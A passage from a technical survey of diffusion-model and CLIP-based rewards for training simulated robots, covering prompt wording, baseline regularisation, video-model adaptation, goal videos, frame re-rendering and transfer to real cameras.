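A single paraphrase is less of a problem than those figures suggest, because each recording had at least five chances to produce a contradiction. One synonym paraphrase reversed GPT-5.1's verdict on the original wording about 4% of the time, and one of the larger changes did so about 10% of the time. These models answer in text, so the percentages don't carry over to a diffusion model's noise predictions. But replacing "person" with "action figure" is a bigger change than swapping synonyms.

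Jeung and colleagues also averaged each score over five new paraphrases, which made contradictions less common but didn't eliminate them. TADPoLe could likewise average over prompts that use different nouns. With $K$ prompts, this would take $K+1$ noise predictions per frame instead of two, because all the prompts can share one unconditional prediction. Averaging would reduce errors specific to one noun, but it wouldn't remove a bias towards photographs that all the nouns share.

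### Adding detail about the pose

The TADPoLe paper tests changes in wording, but the added words change the task. When Luo and colleagues added "hands above head" or "hands on hips" to "a person standing", the arms ended up in the position described both times, which is unlikely to be chance. The last few words must therefore have affected the reward, even though an ordinary standing pose already fits most of the prompt.

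Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that TADPoLe respects fine details. The result is promising for hands on hips, which had a lower success rate than raised arms (64% against 100%) when Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP. Raised arms change the body's outline a lot, while hands on hips only open two small gaps beside the torso. But Luo and colleagues checked the arm positions by eye and left both poses out of their 25-person study. There would be stronger evidence that the reward distinguishes the poses if they had scored all three finished agents with all three prompts and each agent had scored highest on its own prompt.

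The test also doesn't show whether words about appearance help. An agent can match "hands on hips" by moving its arms, but it has no way to act on "plastic" or "computer rendering".

### Describing the style of the picture

Words about appearance have improved image generation by score distillation. McAllister and colleagues replaced the empty prompt, which represents the current image badly, with a description of that image. Their update is

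$$\Delta = w\,\big[\hat\epsilon(x_k; y_{\text{tgt}}) - \hat\epsilon(x_k; y_{\text{src}})\big]$$

where $x_k$ is the noisy image, $w$ is a weight and $y_{\text{tgt}}$ is the ordinary prompt. The source prompt $y_{\text{src}}$ repeats the ordinary prompt and adds a fixed list of flaws, beginning with "oversaturated, smooth, pixelated, cartoon". This is the change that lowered FID from 86.0 to 67.9. It added no computing time, and a version of FID based on CLIP features also improved, from 28.4 to 20.3.

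The exact list mattered little, since five alternatives written by GPT-4 all gave similar-looking images that were better than those from the empty prompt. The timing mattered more, because using the description from the start produced badly formed shapes and unrequested details. The researchers instead ran ordinary score distillation for the first 500 of 2,500 steps before switching to the description. They suspect that the description fits worst at the beginning, when the image doesn't yet resemble the prompt at all. A simulator's style is the same from the first frame to the last, so a description of the style alone shouldn't have this problem.

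The paper's closest case to a simulator frame is its conversion of paintings into realistic images. Because the starting style was known, the paper adds "painting" to the source prompt and uses it from the first step. It shows convincing pictures but gives no score for this task.

McAllister and colleagues argue that the source prompt must also describe the image's content. An earlier method, which used a negative prompt that described poor quality but didn't name what was in the image, had an FID of 91.7, worse than standard score distillation. However, that method also applied its negative prompt only at low noise levels and gave the main prompt much less weight, which may also have affected its score.

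*CURVE* (2025) uses a similar contrast as a reinforcement learning reward for an agent that adjusts photographs. The reward rises as CLIP places the image closer to "a good photo of" the object and further from a prompt for a bad, saturated photo of nothing. Quality belongs in that reward because the agent can improve it. A simulated humanoid cannot change how it is rendered, so it would learn nothing from a reward for looking less like a rendering.

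### Subtracting a baseline prompt from CLIP

Rocamonde and colleagues devised goal-baseline regularisation to remove irrelevant information of this kind from a CLIP reward. It needs a baseline prompt that describes the scene in its default state. For kneeling, the goal prompt is "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline is "a humanoid robot". CLIP turns the goal, the baseline and the frame into vectors of length 1, called $g$, $b$ and $s$ here (this $s$ is a frame's vector, not the look's share of the shift). The program finds $p$, the point nearest to $s$ on the line through $b$ and $g$:

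$$p = b + \frac{(s-b)\cdot(g-b)}{\lVert g-b\rVert^2}\,(g-b)$$

The reward is then

$$R = 1 - \tfrac12\big\lVert \alpha p + (1-\alpha)s - g\big\rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, from 0 to 1. At 0 the formula gives the ordinary cosine reward. To see what $\alpha$ does, write $q = s - p$ for the part of the frame's vector that lies off the line. Since $q$ is at right angles to the line, the reward becomes

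$$R = 1 - \tfrac12\big(\lVert p-g\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\lVert q\rVert^2\big)$$

A larger $\alpha$ thus reduces the influence of everything except the change from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling".

As a toy example, let $b = (1, 0, 0)$ and $g = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$, and let the third number represent how unfamiliar the simulator's rendering looks. A kneeling frame has the vector $(0.48, 0.36, 0.8)$ and a standing frame has $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. The kneeling frame has the larger third number because a folded capsule body resembles fewer photographs.

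- The line's direction is $g - b = (-0.2, 0.6, 0)$, with squared length 0.4.
- For the kneeling frame, the fraction in the formula for $p$ is $(0.104 + 0.216)/0.4 = 0.8$, so $p$ lies 80% of the way from the baseline to the goal.
- For the standing frame, the fraction is $0.04/0.4 = 0.1$, so $p$ lies only 10% of the way.

| Frame | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
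| Standing | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The ordinary reward puts the standing frame slightly ahead, and regularisation corrects the order.

To measure the effect on real frames, Rocamonde and colleagues labelled each frame as kneeling or not and computed the EPIC distance between the reward and the labels. For a task of this kind, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and labels. It is 0 when they correlate perfectly and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated. Regularisation reduced the distance for every CLIP model they tried, with the largest reductions for the small models.

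The benefit for trained agents is much less clear. Kneeling already reached 100% without regularisation, so it could not improve. On the three poses that the humanoid had not fully learned, a regularisation strength of 0.2 made little difference, while 0.4 and 0.6 made the results worse.

The baseline may be partly to blame. One of those goals was "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed", but the baseline was still "a humanoid robot". The line between them includes standing up as well as crossing the arms, so an agent can move along it without using its arms. The baseline "a humanoid robot standing up" would isolate the arms better. But standing would then earn little, and an agent could collect much of the reward by crossing its arms on the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues did not try this baseline.

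A baseline prompt can't replace better rendering. In Mountain Car, training on the original line drawing failed even with regularisation, which projects a frame's vector and can remove irrelevant information. The projection can't add information about a mountain that CLIP didn't recognise in the drawing.

*Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026), a paper on image editing, includes a simpler way to subtract a prompt as one option. It takes the similarity to the target prompt minus the similarity to the source prompt, which is $s\cdot g - s\cdot b$ in the notation above. This difference ranks frames in the same order as full regularisation ($\alpha = 1$), provided that no frame has gone past the goal along the line.

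*CLIP feature-based randomized control using images and text for multiple tasks* (2024) instead subtracts the similarity to a text for the opposite action. It also compares the texts with the change between two consecutive camera images, which cancels much of what stays the same in the scene. For a simulated arm, this could help distinguish "opening a window" from "closing a window", which is impossible from a single frame.

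### A version for simulator frames

TADPoLe could use a baseline prompt too. The following version is an inference from the work on image generation and CLIP; Luo and colleagues compared the task prompt only with an empty one. For kneeling, the two prompts might be:

- Goal: "a plain computer rendering of a humanoid kneeling"
- Baseline: "a plain computer rendering of a humanoid"

The baseline prediction $\hat\epsilon_b$ takes the place of the unconditional one, and $\hat\epsilon_g$ is the prediction with the goal prompt:

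$$r^{\text{align}} = \lVert \hat\epsilon_g - \hat\epsilon_b\rVert^2, \qquad r^{\text{rec}} = \lVert \hat\epsilon_b - \epsilon_0\rVert^2 - \lVert \hat\epsilon_g - \epsilon_0\rVert^2$$

The style words belong in both prompts. McAllister and colleagues put them only in the source prompt because they wanted to change the style. Doing the same here would add the difference between a rendering and a photograph to the score, and changing the pose cannot reduce that difference.

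The baseline prompt might have to cancel nearly all of the look's influence. In an earlier example, two poses contributed $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(-0.2, 0.2)$ to the shift, and a contribution of $(0.3, 0)$ from the look reversed their ranking. If the baseline prompt removed half of the look's influence, the alignment terms would be about 0.10 and 0.04, so the ranking would still be wrong. The second pose moves ahead only when the baseline removes more than five sixths of that influence.

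Subtracting the prediction for "a dog" from the prediction for "a dog walking" should also remove much of the noun's contribution, so the score would depend more on the verb.

The new reconstruction term measures whether the word "kneeling" helps the model recover the added noise, much as Clark and Jaini compared labels on the same noisy image. The alignment term is harder to predict. If a frame clearly shows a kneeling body, the baseline prediction may already preserve the pose, and the extra word would change little. In a standing frame, the same word might make the model redraw much of the image and produce a higher score. The published weights and noise levels might therefore be unsuitable.

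The style words could also fail because Stable Diffusion's training set favoured attractive images. Captions that mention computer rendering therefore probably accompany polished 3D art more often than bare simulator scenes, and the prompt might shift the prediction towards glossy surfaces and dramatic light. Researchers could check for this before training an agent by scoring saved frames, as suggested for the nouns.

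### Tuning the words on known results

If someone tries ten prompts and keeps the one whose agent kneels best, that choice gives the system information about kneeling, even though the training program never receives a label. This hidden supervision makes the reward look better than it would with the first prompt a new user wrote.

Chance alone can make such a search seem to find a much better prompt. If five equally good wordings for the walking humanoid each got one run, the best would score about 56 points above the average, assuming normally distributed returns with the standard deviation of 48 seen between Video-TADPoLe's runs.

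Rocamonde and colleagues report that the prompts in their list were the first ones they tried for every task, so their successes don't depend on a search for the right words. They tried other prompts for the three difficult poses, without much improvement. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which trains agents on feedback from vision-language models, reuses their CartPole prompt for two competing methods because that prompt had already worked. This is fair to those methods, but their CartPole scores don't show how well an untested prompt would do.

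Luo and colleagues (2025) used example videos to choose settings. For each environment, they scored an expert video and a poor one, then looked for a window length, stride and noise level that gave the expert video a higher score. This avoids many compute-intensive training runs, but an expert video is still a demonstration of the task. They don't report choosing prompts this way, though it would be easy to do and would bring in the same supervision. They found that the chosen settings also worked for new prompts in the same environment. Prompt wording could be tested similarly, by choosing it on one behaviour and evaluating it on others.

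*Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) applies this safeguard to robots that follow written instructions. The researchers develop rewording rules on one group of tasks and fix them before looking at the test tasks. The paper also defines the most that rewording alone could add as the success rate with the best rephrasing minus the rate with the original instruction. Someone who picks the wording after seeing the results can claim that whole gain, while rules fixed in advance may achieve only part of it. For a generative reward, a researcher could choose the noun and style words using the kneeling task, then keep them unchanged for the splits and the lotus position.

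Even a prompt chosen this way may suit only one rendering. "Action figure" fits a smooth, plain body but would poorly describe the same humanoid with realistic skin and clothes. "A plain computer rendering" would be false for a real camera. The generators also have different text encoders, with about 340 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and about 123 million in AnimateDiff, so the same phrase may have a different effect in single-frame TADPoLe than in the video version. None of these studies tested alternative wordings across several renderings, so anyone who changes the scene's appearance or replaces the generator would have to check the prompt again.

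## Adapting the model or the frames

Rewording the prompt doesn't change the generator, which still hasn't been trained on the simulator's surfaces, light and bodies. It can learn something about them through further training on in-domain data, meaning images or videos from the simulator. In their 2025 adaptation study, Luo and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with AnimateDiff, the model behind Video-TADPoLe, and trained new agents on the reward from each adapted version. Other researchers have changed what the reward compares, or redrawn the frames before a model scores them.

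### Four ways to adapt a video model

Direct finetuning trains the generator further on captioned videos from the simulator, using its original training objective. Luo and colleagues updated only AnimateDiff's motion module, which links the frames of a video, and left the image-generating parts unchanged. Because there are so few simulator videos, the model may lose some of what it learned from the internet, including how to respond to prompts outside the new data.

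Subject customisation needs only still images. The DreamBooth method trains Stable Diffusion on 20 pictures of the agent, captioned with a rare word that serves as the agent's name. The motion module never receives simulator data, so everything it has learned about walking or opening doors still comes from internet video.

Probabilistic adaptation keeps AnimateDiff frozen. It trains a separate video model on simulator videos alone, with about 109 million parameters to AnimateDiff's 1.5 billion, and combines the noise predictions of the two. Let $\epsilon_\theta$ be the small model's prediction, $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ the frozen model's, $\tau$ the noisy video, $y$ the prompt and $\varnothing$ the absence of a prompt. The combined prediction is

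$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau;\varnothing) + \alpha\big[\epsilon_\theta(\tau;y) + \gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{pre}}(\tau;y) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau;\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the prompt steers the result and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second model. The small model leads here, and AnimateDiff only adds a correction. Inverse probabilistic adaptation, which Luo and colleagues introduced, swaps the roles:

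$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{inv}} = \epsilon_{\text{pre}}(\tau;\varnothing) + \alpha\big[\epsilon_{\text{pre}}(\tau;y) + \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau;y) - \epsilon_{\text{pre}}(\tau;\varnothing)\big]$$

Adding the two models' noise predictions roughly corresponds to multiplying the probabilities they assign to a video, so the combination favours videos that are likely under both.

The published settings for generating videos are $\alpha = 2.5$, with $\gamma = 0.1$ for the first formula and 0.5 for the inverse. Multiplying out the brackets gives

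$$\tilde\epsilon = 2.5\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau;y) - 1.5\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau;\varnothing) + 0.25\,\epsilon_{\text{pre}}(\tau;y)$$

$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{inv}} = 2.5\,\epsilon_{\text{pre}}(\tau;y) - 1.5\,\epsilon_{\text{pre}}(\tau;\varnothing) + 1.25\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau;y)$$

With these settings, AnimateDiff has little influence when the small model leads, but the small model still has substantial influence when AnimateDiff leads. The two versions therefore differ both in which model leads and in how much influence the other model has.

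### Results in Meta-World and walking

The Meta-World test covers nine robot-arm tasks, with three training runs per task. The in-domain videos show seven tasks, but only two of them, closing a door and pushing a coffee mug, are among the nine tested. In the walking test, the in-domain videos show the tested task, and each figure is an average of five runs. The numbers after ± are standard deviations between runs.

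| Reward model | Meta-World success | Humanoid walking | Dog walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen AnimateDiff | 39.8% | 145.8 ± 48.2 | 60.2 ± 8.8 |
| Small in-domain model alone | 30.2% | 2.4 ± 0.3 | 76.2 ± 29.5 |
| Direct finetuning | 31.0% | 111.5 ± 106.4 | 44.6 ± 44.3 |
| Subject customisation (still images) | 44.0% | 174.7 ± 42.7 | 117.9 ± 49.7 |
| Probabilistic adaptation | 40.2% | 1.8 ± 0.2 | 11.3 ± 0.9 |
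| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | 68.3% | 92.6 ± 51.1 | 88.7 ± 9.0 |

Many of the Meta-World averages combine runs that nearly always succeed with runs that never do. With the frozen model, for example, the agent closed the window in 33.3% of attempts with a standard deviation of 47.1, which matches one perfect run and two complete failures. (Probabilistic adaptation has the same 33.3% with a deviation of 57.7, so the paper seems to mix two formulas for the standard deviation.) A single run that switches from failure to success adds 3.7 points to the nine-task average. The 4.2-point gain from still images is therefore about as large as the effect of one lucky run, and the 8.8-point loss from finetuning is about as large as the effect of two or three unlucky ones.

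Inverse adaptation's gain of 28.5 points amounts to nearly eight runs out of 27, which is much harder to attribute to chance. When Luo and colleagues replaced AnimateDiff with another video generator, AnimateLCM, inverse adaptation again raised the success rate, from 37.5% with the frozen model to 65.2%.

The door-opening task is the most convincing evidence for inverse adaptation. Agents trained with either frozen generator never opened the door. With inverse adaptation, the success rate was 65.6% for AnimateDiff and 100% for AnimateLCM. The spread for AnimateDiff suggests that two of its three runs went well. The small model's training videos included a door closing, so it had data on how a simulated door looks and moves, but none on opening one.

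The average of 68.3% is only slightly higher than the roughly 67% that agents averaged on the same nine tasks in the TADPoLe paper with the simulator's own success signal as their reward. TADPoLe's Meta-World reward included that signal, and the 2025 study follows the same general setup. If its agents also received the signal, the main effect of adaptation on tasks other than the door task may have been to stop the video reward from interfering with learning.

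For the dog, still images nearly doubled the return, from 60.2 to 117.9, but the runs varied so much that Welch's t-test gives a p-value of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on which formula for the standard deviation the table uses. The inverse method raised the return less, to 88.7, but the evidence for that gain is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.001 to 0.002, because returns varied little within each group. No method clearly beat the frozen model on the humanoid.

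On the humanoid, it matters which model leads. The small model was useless as a reward there, with a return of 2.4, and the combination it led did no better. When AnimateDiff led, the return stayed at 92.6. Luo and colleagues suspect that a small model trained on a few tasks responds unreliably to new prompts, which does less harm if the large model handles most of the text. This explanation is incomplete, because the two combinations performed about equally well as visual planners, which generate a video of the task for a separate network to convert into actions. The researchers say that such differences between uses are difficult to explain.

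Planning from still images failed, but the still images did not visibly harm the reward. This fits the researchers' argument that a reward model has to evaluate simulator frames but does not have to generate good ones. For prompts with no hand-written reward, such as "a dog jumping", they judged direct finetuning the best method, but they based this on looking at the trained agents.

### A closer look without a better reward

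Finetuning made the generated videos look more like the simulator's. Luo and colleagues measured the difference with Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the video counterpart of FID, where lower values also mean a closer match. On tasks from the adaptation data, FVD fell from 4,625 for frozen AnimateDiff to 946 after finetuning, and it fell just as far on unseen tasks. Yet the reward was no better, with success at 31.0% after finetuning and 39.8% with the frozen model.

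The reason may be that FVD pools videos from many tasks. A generator can have a low FVD even if it produces a convincing video of the arm pressing a button when the prompt asks for an open door, but a reward has to distinguish the two tasks. In the earlier notation, where the prompt's shift is $d = m + s$, finetuning may have reduced $s$, the contribution of the unfamiliar look, while also weakening $m$, the response to what the agent is doing. The adaptation data contained only seven different task captions, which gave the model little variety from which to learn a response to text.

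A second measurement is closer to how the reward uses the model. The researchers added noise to simulator videos at level 700, the level used for the Meta-World reward, and each model then fully denoised them using the prompt. The table gives both distances for tasks from the adaptation data.

| Reward model | FVD, generated from pure noise | FVD, restored from noisy simulator video | Meta-World success |
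|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen AnimateDiff | 4,625 | 2,700 | 39.8% |
| Small in-domain model alone | 2,987 | 603 | 30.2% |
| Direct finetuning | 946 | 1,005 | 31.0% |
| Subject customisation (still images) | 2,213 | 1,079 | 44.0% |
| Probabilistic adaptation | 848 | 623 | 40.2% |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | 929 | 627 | 68.3% |

Luo and colleagues see the low restoration distances of the two combined models as support for inverse adaptation's success, but the rest of the column doesn't support this reading. The small model restored simulator videos best but had the lowest success rate, and the two combined models have almost the same distance even though their success rates differ by 28 points. How much the restoration changes when the prompt is wrong might predict success better, but neither distance measures this.

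The comparison is still good evidence that learning the simulator's look is not enough to make a generator give a good reward. Familiarity with the look may help, but the model must also keep responding to the text.

### What each method costs in demonstrations

Finetuning and both combinations used 25 expert videos from each of seven Meta-World tasks, or 175 in total, and 20 demonstrations of each walking task. Subject customisation used 20 still images per environment, so in principle it needs no demonstration of any behaviour.

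Luo and colleagues chose the noise level based on the scores of an expert video and a poor one, so even subject customisation relied on at least one expert video per environment. Training a simulated dog to walk this way requires a video of one that can already walk.

The search led to different noise levels for different models. In the walking experiments, the finetuned model used 700 for both bodies, inverse adaptation used 600 for the humanoid and 500 for the dog, and subject customisation used 500 for the humanoid and 600 for the dog. Comparing two methods' walking returns therefore also compares their noise levels. In Meta-World, however, all the adapted models used 700.

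Two videos are also a weak test. A setting whose scores are unrelated to the task will still pass half the time by ranking the expert first. The researchers suggest adding videos of intermediate quality where they are available. With five videos, such a setting would rank them all correctly only once in 120 tries.

Videos that are easier to collect might replace some of the expert videos. In the planning experiments, Luo and colleagues also trained the small model on videos of an agent that acted at random 70% of the time. Inverse adaptation did about as well as before, while ordinary probabilistic adaptation got worse. They did not repeat this test with the model as a reward.

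The robot's own attempts are another source of training data. In *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning*, Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a small video model to plan 12 unfamiliar Meta-World tasks, then retrained the model on the attempts that succeeded. The success rate rose from 14.7% to 44.2% over four rounds. When a vision-language model picked out the successes instead of the simulator, the rate rose from 17.0% to 38.4%. The system still needed demonstrations of other tasks to start with.

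Those Meta-World experiments left AnimateDiff out by default because of the visual gap, and planning improved over the rounds with or without it. In the reward study, the best results came from giving AnimateDiff the main role. This difference would make sense if a planner mainly has to reproduce the simulator's look accurately while a reward mainly has to respond to new text, but no experiment tests this directly.

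### Comparing frames with a goal video

A generator can also produce a video of the finished task, and the reward can measure how closely the agent's frames resemble it. In a related method, RLZero used generated frames to search the agent's past experience. Whether using a goal video avoids the rendering gap depends on what the video looks like.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a reward of this type, GenReward, in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They finetuned CogVideoX, which generates a video from a picture and a prompt, on expert robot videos for seven days on 16 GPUs. The main Meta-World experiments use goal videos based on Bridge, a dataset of real robots. The prompt for picking up and placing an object, for example, is "pick up the blue fork". The paper describes the starting picture only as a "task-relevant image", but everything else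 about these videos suggests that it shows a real-robot scene. GenReward therefore compares simulator frames with photographic video, so the rendering gap remains.

GenReward takes 16 frames from the agent's recent history and 16 from the goal video, encodes both with CogVideoX's encoder and computes the cosine similarity. The calculation compares the encodings position by position. If the arm is on the left in one video and on the right in the other, the similarity may be low even though the movements agree. A second term uses one frame of the goal video, which CLIP selects for its match to the prompt, and estimates how likely each action is to lead there. The full reward is

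$$r = \alpha\, r^{\text{video}} + \beta\, r^{\text{frame}} + r^{\text{env}}$$

where $r^{\text{env}}$ is the simulator's own reward. With the simulator's dense hand-written reward as the baseline, GenReward raised the return from 193 to 582 for picking an object out of a hole, from 398 to 822 for picking from a bin and from 154 to 814 for placing on a shelf.

The published weights make it hard to attribute gains of this size to the goal video. The video term has a weight of 0.01 and enters the reward once every 128 steps in a 256-step episode. Since a cosine is at most 1, the term can add at most 0.02 to a return in the hundreds.

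The frame term has no such limit, but its weight is only 0.00001, and its training objective, as printed, doesn't connect it to the goal. Let $x_t$ be the network's estimate for the action at step $t$, and let $\gamma$ now be the discount factor. The objective amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t - \gamma x_{t+1})^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[x_t]$$

with $x_{t+1}$ held fixed during each update. The minimum is at $x_t = 1 + \gamma x_{t+1}$, which gives $x = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for every action in every state. In the usual form of this method, the last term contains the state that the agent actually reaches, and this is what makes the estimate depend on the goal. The researchers' program may follow the usual form. If it follows the printed one, the frame term should approach a constant.

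Their other experiments do suggest that the goal video's content has some effect. When objects teleported in the goal videos, the return for picking and placing fell from 796 to 574, which is still above the 454 from the hand-written reward. On a walking task with distracting backgrounds, Wang and colleagues skipped the finetuning, and the return rose from 640 to 782. However, the main results give the spread over ten episodes, so they don't show how much separate training runs would differ. A goal video of an unrelated task would be a useful control, since any gain from it could not come from information about the goal.

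In *TeViR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) made goal videos that match the simulator's look. Their generator starts from the simulator's first frame, and they trained it on 990 expert videos, 30 for each combination of 11 Meta-World tasks and three camera views. The reward combines similarity to the best-matching goal frame, a bonus for reaching the goal frames in order, and a bonus for exploring. Without any success signal from the simulator, agents closed the window in 96.7% of attempts and pressed a handle from the side in 100%.

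TeViR largely avoids the rendering gap because its video generator was never trained on internet video. It also loses the main attraction of a generative reward, that a new task needs only a new sentence. Its accuracy depends heavily on the goal video. When Chen and colleagues corrupted 12.5% of the goal frames, success fell to 56.7% on the window task and 86.7% on the handle task.

### Turning simulator frames into photographic video

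A video generator can also make the agent's frames look more like the images that reward models were trained on. In *RoboRender*, Huang, Ai and colleagues (2026) adapted the generator Wan2.1 to do this, using about 130,000 clips of real robots. The adapted generator takes the simulator's depth video (the distance from the camera to each visible point), a cut-out of the rendered robot and a prompt describing materials, lighting and background. It produces photorealistic video in which the robot and objects keep their simulated movements.

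Policies trained on these videos succeeded in 71% of trials on real robots. Those trained on raw simulator images succeeded in 10%, and randomly varying the textures and lighting raised this to only 20%. The quality of the conversion also mattered. With videos from NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer2.5, the robot opened a drawer in 30% of trials and a fridge in none, compared with 90% and 70% with RoboRender. Each of these percentages comes from ten trials, but the differences are large.

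All of these policies act on camera images, so the photographic videos taught them what real objects look like. A reward model instead needs to produce a score that rises as the behaviour improves. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *DemoFoundry* (2026) also convert simulator videos into training data for robots, but none of the three projects scores the converted frames to produce a reward. The closest test is ENACT, where redrawing the frames as photographs made no significant difference to vision-language models' answers. Whether conversion would improve a generative reward is therefore an open question.

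Computing time is probably not the obstacle. A faster version of RoboRender takes 4.29 seconds on one high-end GPU to produce an 81-frame clip from three cameras. Converting all two million frames of a TADPoLe humanoid run would take about 29 hours at that speed.

Errors in the conversion are a bigger concern. Zhang and colleagues warn that a video model may copy the layout of its reference pictures, invent objects or drift away from the simulated motion. Their system compares every converted episode with the simulator's state before accepting it. *DemoFoundry* reports an event-alignment score of 80.95% for a released video model and 95.23% for its own adapted version. For ENACT, Wang and colleagues had to put detailed rules in the prompt to keep shapes, lighting and camera settings consistent between frames. An occasional error of this kind may do little harm in a training set, but when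 the converted frames are used to compute a reward, an error that makes a failed attempt look successful reinforces the failure.

Checking every episode would help but would add to the cost. Zhang and colleagues put simulation, conversion and review at $0.80 per episode on average. At that price, a TADPoLe humanoid run of about 6,700 episodes would cost over $5,000, although its episodes differ in length from those Zhang and colleagues used.

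Conversion would also change the body's appearance very little. RoboRender uses the simulator's picture of the robot as a guide, because a robot arm's plain surfaces already look fairly realistic. The same approach would put a humanoid made of capsules in a photographic room without making its body look much more realistic.

### Re-rendering only the frames for the reward

A smaller intervention is to edit only the frames that go to the reward model. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this in *CriticHack* against a different problem, in which a robot earns reward for handling the wrong object. Their reward model, Robometer, was trained to judge robot videos and does not generate images.

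The robot had to open the middle drawer. Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but it also raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer from 14.1% to 25.0%. Robometer gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61, almost as high as the 0.64 for successes and far above the overall average of 0.32.

To correct this, the researchers copied the simulator's state after each attempt and, in the copy, returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its starting position. They rendered the frames again, so that a wrongly opened drawer appeared closed, and gave them to the same reward model. The average score for wrong-drawer attempts dropped to 0.19, while successes still scored 0.61. Training on the new scores increased success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.9.

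The effect was larger in a task where the robot had to stack a red cube next to a similar decoy. With the original score, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. With re-rendered frames, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help in either task, so the improvement came from the changed content.

This experiment shows that researchers can edit reward frames separately from the physics, though it does not reduce the rendering gap because the style of the frames stays the same. Separate editing would suit TADPoLe well because its policy never receives the images. The reward frames could, for example, show the humanoid with differently coloured limbs or from the angle that hides the least of its body.

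But editing also removes information. If the program always closes the other drawers before rendering, a robot that opens two drawers looks as if it opened only one. This did not become a problem in the drawer task. The share of attempts that opened the other drawer, whether or not they succeeded, rose about as much with re-rendered frames (4.7 points) as with the simulator's own success signal (5.0 points).

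Luo and colleagues also derived a way to predict such errors before training. Suppose that training raises the reward but penalises departures from the initial policy, with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty. As the penalty starts to loosen, the probability $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes according to

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61, against 0.32 for the attempts it could replace, so by this formula the robot should open it more often. The formula's predictions were correct in all nine of the paper's main studies, and the researchers made seven of them in advance. The check took 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, while one training run took 5,040.

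The same check could show whether a generative reward scores some poses higher because of how they look. Researchers could sort a humanoid's early attempts into standing, crouching and collapsed, then compare the average scores for the prompt "a person kneeling". The check would be less reliable here than in the drawer task, because TADPoLe starts from an untrained policy and trains for much longer. If the early attempts don't include kneeling, the check could only identify which failures the reward encourages first.

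## From simulator frames to real-robot cameras

Generators learned from photographs, so replacing simulator frames with pictures from a real camera might seem to close the rendering gap. But the question of whether a generative reward "transfers" to real robots can refer to three different claims:

- The same frozen reward ranks real-camera footage correctly, giving higher scores to footage that fits the prompt better.
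- A policy that learned from the reward in simulation works on a real robot.
- A generative reward or value model trained on a robot's own footage works on that robot.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish another. TADPoLe's policies act on joint states, and training ends before the policy reaches a robot, so one could succeed on hardware even if the reward gave nonsense scores to real images. Its success would depend on how closely the simulator's friction, motors and delays match the robot's. A reward could also rank every real recording correctly while the policy it trained in simulation falls over on the real robot. Nor does good ranking guarantee that training on real images would work, because the policy can exploit errors in the reward that the recordings don't reveal. A model trained on the robot's own footage has already learned how that robot looks, so its success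 is weak evidence about how a frozen generator would perform.

There is little evidence on whether policies trained with generative rewards transfer to real robots. Luo and colleagues ran all their TADPoLe experiments in simulation. They also started every humanoid and dog episode from the same joint positions, because robustness to the starting pose was not their aim. A policy trained this way would probably be fragile on a real robot, whose starting position always varies slightly. RoboRender's policies did work on real robots, but they were not trained with a generative reward.

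### What a real camera changes

A real camera records grain, wear, reflections and soft shadows, so the part of the prompt's shift caused by unfamiliar-looking images should shrink. Some shift will probably remain, because web photographs seldom show robot grippers, and a prompt about opening a drawer may still move the prediction towards a human hand.

Robot cameras are also mounted in places that photographers rarely choose. In images from a wrist camera, the gripper fills much of the frame and the background shifts whenever the wrist moves. The mismatch with the reward model's training images therefore changes with the robot's state, so it can alter what an agent learns. Wide lenses may add to the problem, since they lowered a vision-language model's scores in ENACT.

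TeViR, the goal-video reward by Chen and colleagues, combines several views because the robot's arm can hide the object at the moment of contact. In their simulated tests, a close view alone gave too little guidance, but leaving it out made training unstable on tasks that need careful handling, such as closing a window. For their real tasks, they weighted a side view 0.8, a close view 0.5 and the top view 0. They argue that people can place real cameras to avoid occlusion, and so would not need to tune the weights for each task.

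Motion blur makes fast-moving parts harder to detect. Suppose blur spreads a limb over $m$ times as many positions in the image encoding and divides its contrast by $m$. The earlier formula for visibility through noise then gives

$$D_{\text{blurred}} = \frac{c}{m}\sqrt{mN}\,\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_k}{1-\bar\alpha_k}} = \frac{D}{\sqrt m}$$

A limb smeared over twice its area is therefore about 29% less visible to an ideal detector. This problem is new with real cameras, because simulators usually draw each frame as if the shutter were instantaneous.

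Ordinary sensor noise is probably less serious. TADPoLe adds much more noise itself, and TeViR, which compares clean encodings, tolerates a moderate amount. In simulation, Chen and colleagues added noise with a hundredth of the signal's power to the goal videos, and agents still succeeded 90% of the time on one task and 97% on another. When the noise had a tenth of the signal's power, success fell to 57% and 7%. Noise in the camera images would affect the other input to the same comparison.

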